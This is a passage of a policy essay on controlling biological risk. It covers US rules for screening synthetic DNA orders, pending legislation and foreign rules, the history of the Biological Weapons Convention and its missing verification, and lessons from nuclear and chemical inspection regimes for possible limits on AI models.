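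The new policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory. A supplier that screens orders cannot see what such a machine produces after the sale. The policy therefore requires the machine to refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. This requirement applies only to new machines. Manufacturers are encouraged, but not required, to buy back or exchange older ones, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on coverage in *Science*.

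The penalties fall on funding recipients. A violation can immediately end their funding and make them ineligible for more for up to five years. Compliance also matters under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have good reason to supervise what their laboratories buy.

Screening used to put suppliers at risk of losing customers. Under this design, a supplier that does not screen after October 2027 will lose every customer with federal life-sciences funding. The government can achieve this without inspecting every supplier in the world, because customers will take their business to approved ones.

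The policy's weakness is that it depends on money and on the president. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer quoted by 王, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said NIST had a great deal to do in a short time without assured funds. A later administration can revise the policy, as happened to the 2024 framework. Suppliers that expect this may hesitate to invest in better screening.

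### If suppliers screen only the customers the rule covers

NSTM-6 does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Cerles and colleagues cite an estimate that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy encourages screening of all orders but provides no way to enforce it. NTI notes that a supplier with both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost.

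Suppose a supplier has both covered and uncovered customers, screening costs $15 per order, and a fraction f of orders come from covered customers. Screening only those orders saves 15(1 − f) dollars per order, averaged over all orders. But the supplier must then separate the two groups, which adds administrative costs and some risk to its reputation. Suppose these come to $3 per order. The supplier will screen everyone if 15(1 − f) is less than 3, which happens when f is above 80%.

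| Share of orders from covered customers | Average saving from screening only them | Saving after the $3 cost of separating | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1.50 | −$1.50 | Screen everyone |
| 50% | $7.50 | $4.50 | Screen only covered customers |
| 10% | $13.50 | $10.50 | Screen only covered customers |

The real figures are unknown, and universal screening could be more attractive than this example suggests. A supplier that has already built an approved system can probably screen one more order for less than the average cost, and many large suppliers screened all their customers before anyone required it. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Science* that he hoped the policy would push companies to screen everyone. That seems likely for suppliers that sell mainly to universities, but much less likely for those that compete on price for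 private customers.

If suppliers do separate their customers, screening will provide less protection than the number of screened orders implies. Researchers with federal grants usually work at institutions that know who they are and already have safety committees. An attacker without such a position would order as a private customer. If a supplier screened three quarters of its orders but none of the privately funded ones, the screening would not stop this attacker from buying there. It would still guard against an insider at a funded laboratory.

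Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, supports screening but considers it only one measure among many, partly because an attacker does not need to start with synthetic DNA. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

### Bills in Congress and rules in other countries

Only Congress can close the gap for private buyers nationwide. On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741). Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The Commerce Department would write the rules. According to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, the maximum fines would be $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation.

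A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August. It went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI thinks each bill has strengths and wants the new Congress to combine the bills early in 2027. The combined law would cover every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer, whether the customer was American or foreign. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue rules and would review them every two years. NIST would include AI-designed sequences in its tests.

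Some states have tried to act alone. In 2021 Maryland considered a bill to certify suppliers. A technology trade group objected that the subject needed federal regulation rather than a patchwork of state laws, and the sponsors withdrew the bill. California passed a narrower law in 2022 that requires its state university system to adopt guidance on buying from careful suppliers. Legislators in California and New York have since proposed broader requirements. The signatories of the June letter also feared a patchwork, but encouraged states to act on the basis of existing federal and industry guidelines.

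Other governments have chosen different degrees of compulsion:

| Measure | Whom it binds | Enforcement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American policy, NSTM-6 | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | Loss of funding for up to five years | Full force in October 2027 |
| American Senate bill, S. 3741 | Suppliers, whoever funds the customer | Fines | Not passed |
| EU Biotech Act | Any business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | National audits, fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue | Proposed; adoption possible in 2027 |
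| British guidance | Nobody | None | Published in October 2024 |
| New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers | Official approval, offences for breaking the rules | Stalled |

The European Commission proposed the Biotech Act in December 2025. It would cover private customers, make suppliers report suspicious transactions and require benchtop machines to include screening. Each member state would enforce it, so its effect could vary with how seriously national authorities carried out their audits. Fines would grow with the size of the company, so a supplier with annual revenue of $400 million could owe up to $20 million. By comparison, a fine of $750,000 equals the cost of screening 50,000 orders at $15 each. A large supplier might save that much by not screening, so the smaller fine might not deter it unless regulators could impose it repeatedly.

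Britain's screening guidance is detailed but voluntary. It asks suppliers to verify every customer and update their information every 18 months, and asks both suppliers and users to keep records of sensitive orders for at least three years. A British supplier that follows all this advice still bears the full first-mover cost. New Zealand's bill would make screening compulsory, but it is part of a wider reform of genetic technology and has stalled because of a dispute about genetically modified organisms, not screening. Putting a widely supported safeguard into a controversial law risks this kind of delay.

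### Whether the American market can replace a treaty

Mehta and Hopkins argue that the United States can spread screening abroad without negotiating a treaty or persuading each government. American customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, depending on which products analysts include. Any supplier that wants to sell to them must meet American requirements, wherever it is based. Since many of those suppliers also sell elsewhere, Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could plausibly reduce risk from roughly half of global orders.

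The mechanism has some support. Two Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the IGSC and attest that they screen orders, although China has no national guidance on screening. Their membership shows that suppliers can adopt a foreign standard for commercial reasons, but not how well they apply it. Nearly all the companies that provide screening services are American, so foreign suppliers may also adopt American methods by buying the service.

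The estimate of one half is less secure. Mehta and Hopkins cite a note on the share of American research that is federally funded, which does not explain how American rules would reach half of world orders. If a law covered every American purchase and American customers bought 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, suppliers would also have to screen about 17% of foreign orders to reach one half. If the American share were 30%, they would have to screen about 29%. Both figures are believable, but only if suppliers apply the same checks to all their customers.

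NSTM-6 covers fewer purchases than such a law would. Drug companies are among the largest buyers of DNA. Nobody has published the share of American DNA purchases that federal money pays for, so the next table shows what share of world purchases the policy would reach under different assumptions if suppliers screened only covered customers.

| Federally funded share of American purchases | If Americans buy 30% of the world's DNA | If Americans buy 40% |
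|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 20% |
| 75% | 23% | 30% |
| 100% | 30% | 40% |

The policy would therefore cover well under half of world purchases unless suppliers extended their checks voluntarily. Its additional effect would be smaller still, because many of the suppliers it covers already screen. It would mainly test those suppliers and prompt others that want American university customers to start screening.

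Restricting access to the American market does not affect a supplier that sells nothing to Americans. Many small suppliers in Asia, Africa and Latin America serve local laboratories, and as their own markets grow, American customers could become less important to them. As in the earlier example of ten AI tools, partial coverage would still stop some attackers, mainly those who give up after a few refusals. A European Union law would help by closing a second large market to careless suppliers.

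The American approach also depends on keeping the US market open to foreign suppliers that comply. Mehta and Hopkins note that the discovery of an illegal laboratory run by Chinese nationals near Las Vegas led to calls for tighter measures, especially against Chinese suppliers. If the United States excluded those suppliers, they would lose their commercial reason to follow American rules. Mistrust between the two countries can also stop suppliers from warning each other about suspicious customers. Market access can persuade suppliers in both countries to screen orders, but without an agreement to exchange information, they may not notice that the same person has approached suppliers in each country.

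Mehta and Hopkins propose to build on market access with the ISO standard and with trade agreements in which countries recognise each other's certificates. This would make compliance cheaper for suppliers that sell in several markets. It would also require some of the diplomacy that market access was meant to avoid, although negotiators would have a narrower technical question to settle than in a new treaty.

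The same method could work for AI companies that sell access to closed models, since a government could make safeguards a condition of selling to public bodies or to anyone in its territory. It would work poorly for open-weight models, because a developer that gives away a model's weights may have no sales to lose.

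## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspectors

Control of a large market can change how DNA suppliers behave, but it does not stop a government from making biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, prohibits its members from developing, producing or stockpiling them. Nearly every country has joined. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 states parties and four states that have signed but not ratified. But the treaty has no inspectors, and no member has to show that it is complying.

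### From banning use to banning possession

The first treaty against biological weapons, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, banned only their use. It followed the gas attacks of the First World War and also banned the use of poison gas. Grunden and Tuovinen (2025), in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, point out that the protocol did not cover manufacture, stockpiling, transfers or verification. Many members also reserved the right to reply in kind, so for them it was only a promise not to use such weapons first. Japan, which had signed the protocol without ratifying it, attacked China with biological weapons during the Second World War.

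For decades governments negotiated over biological and chemical weapons together, which held up agreement on both. According to the history in the U.S. State Department's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, armies had used chemical weapons in modern war, and many states kept them to deter further use. These states would not give them up without reliable assurance that their rivals had done the same. In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The United States supported the idea, but the Soviet Union warned that a separate treaty might intensify the chemical arms race.

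On 25 November 1969 President Nixon unconditionally renounced biological warfare. He ordered the Defense Department to plan the disposal of its stocks and limited future research to defensive work such as immunisation. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins. Canada, Sweden and Britain then declared that they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any. The Soviet Union dropped its objection to a separate treaty in March 1971, and by August the two superpowers had submitted identical drafts. The UN General Assembly commended the text by 110 votes to 0 in December, and the convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

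### What the treaty requires

The convention has only 15 articles. These are the ones that matter most for its enforcement:

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| I | Members must never develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins without a peaceful justification, or weapons designed to use them |
| II | Members must destroy existing stocks, or convert them to peaceful uses, within nine months |
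| III | Members must not transfer these items to anyone, or help any state to make them |
| IV | Members must prohibit and prevent the same activities on their own territory |
| V | Members must consult one another to solve problems |
| VI | A member can complain to the UN Security Council and must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts |
| VII | Members must help a state that the Council decides a violation has endangered |
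| X | Members must facilitate the exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes |

Article I bans agents and toxins of any origin, in "types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A laboratory may keep a small culture of a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine, but the same culture becomes illegal if the purpose is a weapon. Because Article I does not list forbidden organisms, the ban also covers organisms that nobody has discovered or designed yet.

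Members confirmed this reading at their first review conference. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, a historical article on the beginnings of genetic engineering, they agreed in 1980 that the ban covered weapons made with recombinant DNA, a technique invented after the treaty opened for signature. By the same reasoning, it covers a weapon designed with AI. But compliance depends on purpose, which is much harder to observe than the presence of a banned substance.

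The complaints procedure in Article VI is flawed because the Security Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation of themselves or their allies. No state used it until 2022, when Russia asked the Council to investigate its allegations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

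### Why states could agree

Two sources cast doubt on one explanation for the agreement, that biological weapons were not worth having. Nixon's announcement gave the impression that the weapons were uncontrollable and that the American programme had failed to produce usable ones, but *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, says the opposite was true. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, says that secret American field trials had demonstrated the weapons' power to kill on a large scale. It suggests that American planners feared poorer hostile countries would acquire a cheap counterweight to the American nuclear arsenal, and that Nixon wanted to persuade those countries that biological weapons were not worth the effort.

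The reviewer presents this motive as plausible but not proven by the records. Still, it shows that an effective weapon can have little value to a particular state. The United States already had nuclear missiles, so it lost little by giving up biological weapons and gained if other countries did the same. It could therefore act before its main rival had promised anything.

Moral revulsion also played a part. The convention's preamble describes the use of such weapons as "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", and the American government faced heavy criticism in 1969 for spraying toxic herbicides in Vietnam. Revulsion helps explain why no government openly defended biological weapons. But it can't be the whole explanation, because gas had caused at least as much horror since the First World War, and states did not agree to ban chemical weapons completely until the 1990s.

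The third explanation is that the treaty required so little of governments. They did not have to open a laboratory or a military base to foreigners. France abstained in the General Assembly partly because it thought the international controls inadequate, although it banned the weapons in its own law the next year. China called the convention a "sham" because it left out chemical weapons.

The Soviet Union provides the best evidence for this third explanation. It signed the treaty but kept its weapons programme, which it could hardly have done under inspection. The weapons' low value to a nuclear power accounts better for the American decision. A government that would not want biological weapons even if its rivals had them faces neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game, and it will comply without inspections. Inspections matter for governments that want the weapons, and in 1972 nobody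 could tell from a signature which governments those were.

### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and was one of the three governments responsible for receiving other states' ratifications. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* reports that Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet offensive programme had existed for as long as the convention and was still active. One part of the programme used recombinant DNA and began before the convention came into force. When the 1980 conference agreed that such work was illegal, the Soviet Union had already been doing it for at least five years.

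The first public sign of the programme was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions publicly in March 1980, but no country took a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Western governments were also badly prepared to interpret the accident. Davis writes that after 1972 they "went to sleep" to the possibility of biological weapons programmes elsewhere. They cut budgets, closed intelligence desks and let people with technical knowledge retire or move to other work. Even after Sverdlovsk, a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous".

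Much stronger evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a large weapons programme hidden inside a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Britain and the United States first pressed the Soviet leadership in private. After Yeltsin's admission, the two countries and Russia agreed in September 1992 to visit one another's sites. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never let the other two into its military biological facilities.

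The lack of verification also left doubts about how the programme ended. *The Covid19 pandemic in the nexus of biological weapons control*, a German-language article, notes that nobody could independently check and document the dismantling of past programmes. The United States still questions whether Russia and China have completely ended theirs, and Russia accuses the United States of doing banned research in other countries. The treaty gives a state that is complying no agreed way to prove it. Some Western researchers have also criticised American biodefence projects for coming close to the legal limit.

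### The attempt to add inspections

In 1991, before the Soviet programme was officially confirmed, members began to look for a way to check compliance. Their third review conference set up a group of government experts to study the scientific and technical aspects of possible verification measures. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures, including declarations, inspections and continuous monitoring. It reported by consensus that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could be useful.

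A special conference in September 1994 then created a second group, open to all members, to draft a legally binding agreement. By March 2001 its chairman had produced a complete draft protocol. It would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities each year and accept visits to them. A new international organisation would have investigated suspected violations.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that further changes could not save it. One reason, according to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, was that the protocol would create a false belief that an international organisation could effectively verify whether a state had a biological weapons programme. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much of the same equipment, so an inspector who found nothing suspicious would not have ruled out weapons work. American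 officials also feared that visits would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

Supporters of the protocol, including most of the United States' European allies, thought that declarations and visits would make cheating harder to hide and more expensive. They did not expect the protocol to prove any country innocent, but they thought an imperfect system was better than none. Developing countries complained that the export controls connected with the protocol discriminated against them.

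After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had much wider powers than the protocol would have granted, yet Iraq did not admit to an offensive biological programme until 1995. Sceptics of the protocol could cite the four-year delay, while supporters could cite the inspectors' eventual success. The American warning about false confidence was reasonable, but Davis's account weakens it as an argument for having no inspections, because Western governments became complacent after 1972 without any inspections to reassure them.

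The negotiations worked by consensus, so American opposition ended them. In December 2001 the United States also proposed permanently closing the negotiating group, and the fifth review conference adjourned for a year. From 2003 members held annual meetings of experts and diplomats, but they did not negotiate on verification again for two decades.

### Yearly declarations in place of inspections

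Official information about compliance comes mainly from yearly declarations called confidence-building measures. The 1986 review conference introduced them, experts worked out the procedures in 1987, and the 1991 review conference extended them. Governments report on their high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine factories, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws and any past offensive programmes.

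Members have agreed to file these declarations every year, but the treaty does not require them and there is no penalty for not filing. For most of the scheme's history, fewer than half of the members filed in a typical year. The share rose to roughly half in the early 2020s, which would be about 95 countries.

Some countries that don't submit annual declarations may lack staff, so a missing declaration is weak evidence of a weapons programme. A completed declaration is not strong evidence of compliance either, because nobody is responsible for checking it. The Soviet Union took part in the first exchanges of declarations while concealing its weapons programme. The declarations are more useful as a starting point for questions, since a government that has described its laboratories every year will find it harder to explain one it left out.

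### The working group's seven subjects

The ninth review conference, in 2022, put verification back on the agenda and created a working group on strengthening the convention, with 60 days of meetings over four years. The group must report to the tenth review conference in 2027, although members had hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, describes what delegates had settled on each of the group's seven subjects by August 2026. Guthrie's reports on the February meeting, CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), cover the earlier agreements.

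| Subject | Position after the August 2026 session |
|---|---|
| International cooperation and assistance | A new mechanism and trust fund planned; dispute over who may give money and oversee it |
| Science and technology | A new advisory mechanism planned; most details agreed |
| Confidence-building and transparency | Whole section agreed |
| Compliance and verification | A new group to discuss these from 2027; almost all its topics agreed, but not whether measures must be legally binding |
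| National implementation | Text on education and awareness agreed in February |
| Help for states that suffer an attack | Linked paragraphs on offers of help agreed in February |
| Organisation and finance | A larger support staff agreed, with the number of posts left blank |

On verification, the working group's main result would be another working group to consider what an inspection system might contain; it is not negotiating the system itself. The science mechanism would produce something sooner. A committee of up to 25 experts, acting as individuals rather than government representatives, would help assess new developments, and member states would receive a report every year. The working group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, opened the August session by mentioning reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned that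 such capabilities could outpace governments' ability to prevent their misuse.

### Progress and deadlock in 2026

Measured by word count, delegates had agreed about 60% of the draft, at least informally, when the February session began and 75% when it ended. By the end of August the figure was 93.5%. However, Meyer had warned in February that the remaining text might be the hardest to agree. All the agreement is also provisional, because no state has to stand by the parts it has accepted unless members adopt the whole report.

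The August session began badly. Delegates had approved many paragraphs in informal meetings, and Meyer expected them to confirm these quickly in the formal session, but a delegate objected to the first one and more objections followed. He sent everyone home early and told them to think about whether they wanted "to be serious". The mood improved when he divided the work among small groups, although some delegations had only one person available and could not follow them all.

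Meyer set three subjects aside because they were too divisive for the full meeting: the role of consensus, the powers of the annual meeting of members, and sanctions and trade restrictions. The last is part of an old dispute over access to biological technology. Exporting countries want to decide for themselves what is too dangerous to sell, and importing countries want a way to challenge refusals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also identifies these transfer controls as one of the most contested issues.

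CBW Events reports that the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft, but that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. Their ministers met a week before the August session and agreed to cooperate more closely in international forums, including the BWC. Russia also wanted the yearly declarations to cover military laboratories that countries run abroad, a proposal related to its accusations against the United States.

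The United States also objected often. It alone opposed letting the trust fund accept money from donors outside the treaty, such as the European Union. The Netherlands replied that if the EU could not contribute, the Netherlands probably would not either. The United States also wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a model code of conduct for scientists. It had argued for endorsing the guidelines in 2022, but Guthrie (2025) reported that by 2025 it would not accept an endorsement that mentioned only them. A change of government can therefore reopen a point that other members thought was settled.

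The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates in a video message to reach consensus that week. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* quotes his warning that AI and other new tools were making biology's destructive power "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before". According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), he also pointed out that the convention still had no permanent scientific body and no way to verify compliance.

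The annual meeting of members, on 14 to 16 December, is due to set the dates of the 2027 review conference. Most of the working group's recommendations could take effect only after that conference adopted them. Meyer wants the conference to put some of them into practice immediately rather than only start another process, because the next review conference will not be until 2032.

The consequences of failure would probably go beyond an unfinished report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie doubts that many states would pay for four more years of talks. A few delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which has no article on peaceful cooperation for members to bargain over. The Protocol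 could support investigations of alleged attacks, but it bans only use, so it would do little to stop someone still developing a weapon.

### How one objector can block the rest

The working group decides by consensus. In practice the chair asks whether anyone objects to a text, and it passes if nobody does. A state can let a text pass without supporting it or speaking, but any member can block it.

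Suppose five states would each accept inspections up to some level of strictness on a scale from 0 to 10, and that their limits are 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9. A majority could adopt inspections at level 7, because three of the five would accept them. Consensus would allow only level 1, because the least willing state sets the level for everyone. This is Hirshleifer's weakest-link formula applied to a treaty text instead of a safeguard. Consensus also gets harder to reach as membership grows. If each of 189 members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that none would object would be only about 15%. Real governments coordinate their positions, so the odds could be better or worse.

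Consensus also lets a state block a measure it does not oppose in order to get something else it wants. The working group's draft is a single package, so a government that cares mainly about trade restrictions can hold up the science committee until others make concessions. Delegates have written the science and cooperation mechanisms to mirror each other because some governments will not accept one without equal treatment for the other. This bargaining can produce agreements that governments would not have reached on either subject alone, but it can also delay a widely supported measure over an unrelated dispute.

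Many governments defend the consensus rule. Some delegates argued in February that cooperation among states rests on consensus, and a small country may see the rule as its only protection against large ones. The rule also has a practical justification, because a majority cannot force a sovereign state to let inspectors in. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect once a majority of members accepts it, but only for those that do. Ninety-five states could therefore introduce inspections among themselves. They would pay for the system and expose their own laboratories, while the countries they most wanted to inspect could stay out. Abolishing the consensus rule would make a stronger text easier to adopt, but it would not make those countries accept inspections.

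For AI, the consensus rule matters more in the everyday work of the proposed new bodies. Some delegations wanted the science mechanism to report by consensus, which could allow one expert to weaken a warning, though many of them accepted that a report could set out conflicting views. The draft also provides for temporary groups on particular topics, which could meet at 60 days' notice or sooner. In February, delegates still disagreed about whether the annual meeting could create such a group or whether only the review conference, held every five years, could do so. If a group on AI had to wait for a review conference, several generations of models could come out before it started work.

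Members have given the annual meeting more power before. When the 2016 review conference could not agree on a work programme, it handed the task to the 2017 annual meeting, which adopted one for 2018 to 2020. That meeting also needed consensus, but it gave members another chance to agree after one year instead of five.

### Whether the ban reaches individuals

The convention binds states, whereas much of the concern about AI is that it could help individuals or small groups. Article IV covers them indirectly by requiring each member to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the development, production and possession of biological weapons on its territory. *Complementarity of International Instruments in the Field of Biosecurity* explains that later review conferences added understandings about how members should carry out this duty. A person who makes a biological weapon with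 a chatbot's help does not violate the treaty, but national law should make it a crime.

This protection depends on how good each country's laws and police are. Article IV leaves members to act through their own constitutional processes, sets no minimum penalty and does not mention DNA suppliers or software. A government can meet it with a detailed licensing system or a single line in its criminal code. If a country has no adequate law, other members can raise the matter with its government, but they have no court to take the case to.

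How the treaty applies to AI developers is less clear. Suppose a company in one country publishes an open-weight model, and a man in a second country uses it to plan an attack. The first country has not transferred a biological agent, a toxin or a weapon, so it has probably not broken Article III. The second country must prohibit what the man is doing and try to prevent it, but it has no power over the company. If both governments have ordinary criminal laws and enforce them, neither has clearly violated the convention, even though nobody has controlled the model.

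A government could argue that safeguards on AI models have become one of the "necessary measures" under Article IV, since the wording is broad enough and members have previously agreed to apply the ban to a new technology. But that agreement, reached in 1980, only confirmed that weapons made with recombinant DNA were illegal, and did not tell governments how to regulate the technique. An understanding that AI developers must test their models or restrict access to them would place new burdens on the countries that have such companies, including the United States and China, and either could block it. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures under the treaty should cover AI-enabled risks. Until members agree on what that requires, each government decides for itself whether its duty to prevent biological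 weapons extends to the AI models its companies release.

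## Verification: checking compliance without exposing secrets

If the United States and China each promised to keep dangerous biological help out of their companies' AI models, each would want to verify that the other had kept its word. A government that shows inspectors more makes its compliance easier to check, but it may also reveal military or commercial secrets. Negotiators have found workable compromises between verification and secrecy for nuclear and chemical treaties, but not for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

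### Enough access to catch cheating, but not too much

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often gain by agreeing to limit them, yet such agreements are rare. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections could remove this fear, but that states refuse them because the rival would learn too much. A visit to confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons could also show the visitors how to attack it.

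An agreement therefore has to meet two conditions:

- Transparency: monitors must be likely enough to detect cheating that it does not pay.
- Security: what the monitoring side learns must not be so useful that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the agreement.

If no level of access meets both, there will be no agreement, even though both sides would have been better off with one.

A simplified version of their model shows how much detection an agreement needs. A state can try to build a banned weapon at a cost of k. Before the next check, the attempt succeeds with probability λ and gives the state a weapon worth G. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, monitors detect it with probability τ. A state that succeeds or is caught loses the rewards of the agreement, worth S. It will comply if:

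[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is what the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose S is 20 and k is 4:

| Chance of success before the next check (λ) | Value of the weapon (G) | Detection rate needed (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 22% |
| 20% | 100 | 75% |
| 20% | 40 | 0% |

Suppose also that inspections with a detection rate above 50% would reveal too much about this state's other secrets. An agreement could then work in the first row but not in the second. AI could move a country from the first row to the second by speeding up weapons work, even if nothing about the inspectors changed. In the third row, the weapon is worth so little that the state complies without inspections, as the United States did when it gave up biological weapons in 1969.

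Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it feared the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew how well Iraq had hidden its earlier work, so they presumed that the programmes were continuing despite the lack of direct evidence. The United States invaded in 2003.

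Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general arms limit would have required because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could monitor without inspections. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside the other's territory.

The three arms races in the study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off matters, but other causes also contributed. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises a 2026 book in which Vaynman argues that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreement possible. The model is also about states that might arm, whereas in AI-enabled biological risk the offender may be a company or an individual. A government could therefore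 keep its promise in good faith and still fail to prevent an attack.

### When civilian and military work look alike

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, but states have managed to control only some of these technologies. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute the difference to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and when integration is high, their access also reveals information unrelated to the agreement.

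They classified 24 weapons technologies and examined 29 episodes. The table gives examples of what they found:

| | Military use is easy to distinguish | Military use is hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: states agreed limits | Nuclear technology: states agreed limits and accepted intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships: states agreed limits and relied on their own intelligence | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

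Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand group the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the BWC, which they treat as support for their theory because it has no working verification. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, since it counts both a missing treaty and a weak one as support. They also made the classifications themselves.

The ease of verifying limits on a technology can change over time. In the 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. An American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed because it required inspections that the Soviet Union would not accept. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American intelligence could then tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding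 inspections. Governments and companies may therefore be able to make limits on a technology easier to verify by changing how they build it and where they keep it.

A reader can apply the two studies to a proposed agreement by asking how quickly a party could cheat and what it would gain, whether outsiders could recognise cheating, and what else they would see while checking. The next table answers the last two questions for four cases.

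| | What an inspector could look for | Whether cheating looks different from permitted work | What else the inspector might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Missing or undeclared uranium and plutonium | Often not, but inspectors can measure the material | Mainly nuclear secrets |
| Chemical plants | Listed chemicals, and quantities that do not match the records | Usually only during a visit | Trade secrets |
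| Biology | Capacity, equipment or records that do not fit the stated purpose | Often not even during a visit | Trade secrets, gaps in a country's defences |
| AI models | Large computing sites, test results, answers to dangerous questions | Partly, by using the model | Model weights, training methods, military uses |

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors check

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bans most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons but lets them produce fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium a bomb needs) for peaceful purposes. In return, they must admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspectors compare each plant's records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to keep watch between visits.

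An agreement that limits fissile material needs less intrusive inspections than one that limits only the final step of turning the material into a weapon. Coe and Vaynman point out that the plants that make the material are large, few and slow, whereas a state could carry out the final step quickly at any of many military bases and pass the work off as tests of ordinary explosives.

The inspections also reveal little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspections would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack by showing that West Germany was not building a bomb.

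Even this system has gaps. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, they could miss 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA considers enough for one bomb. Inspectors who visit only declared plants can also miss secret ones, and Iraq concealed much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War.

Chemical weapons are a harder case because the industry that could make them also supplies much of the economy. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore lists the chemicals of greatest concern and requires states to declare the plants that make or use them above certain amounts. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) make routine visits to check that the chemicals, quantities and equipment match the declarations.

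A secret plant would not appear in a declaration, so the convention also lets any member request a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state cannot refuse, but it can cover sensitive equipment and restrict access to some areas if it offers another way to resolve the suspicion. The OPCW's executive council can stop an abusive request only by a three-quarters vote, so a few allies of the inspected state cannot block an inspection. Under the BWC, by contrast, one veto in the Security Council can prevent an investigation.

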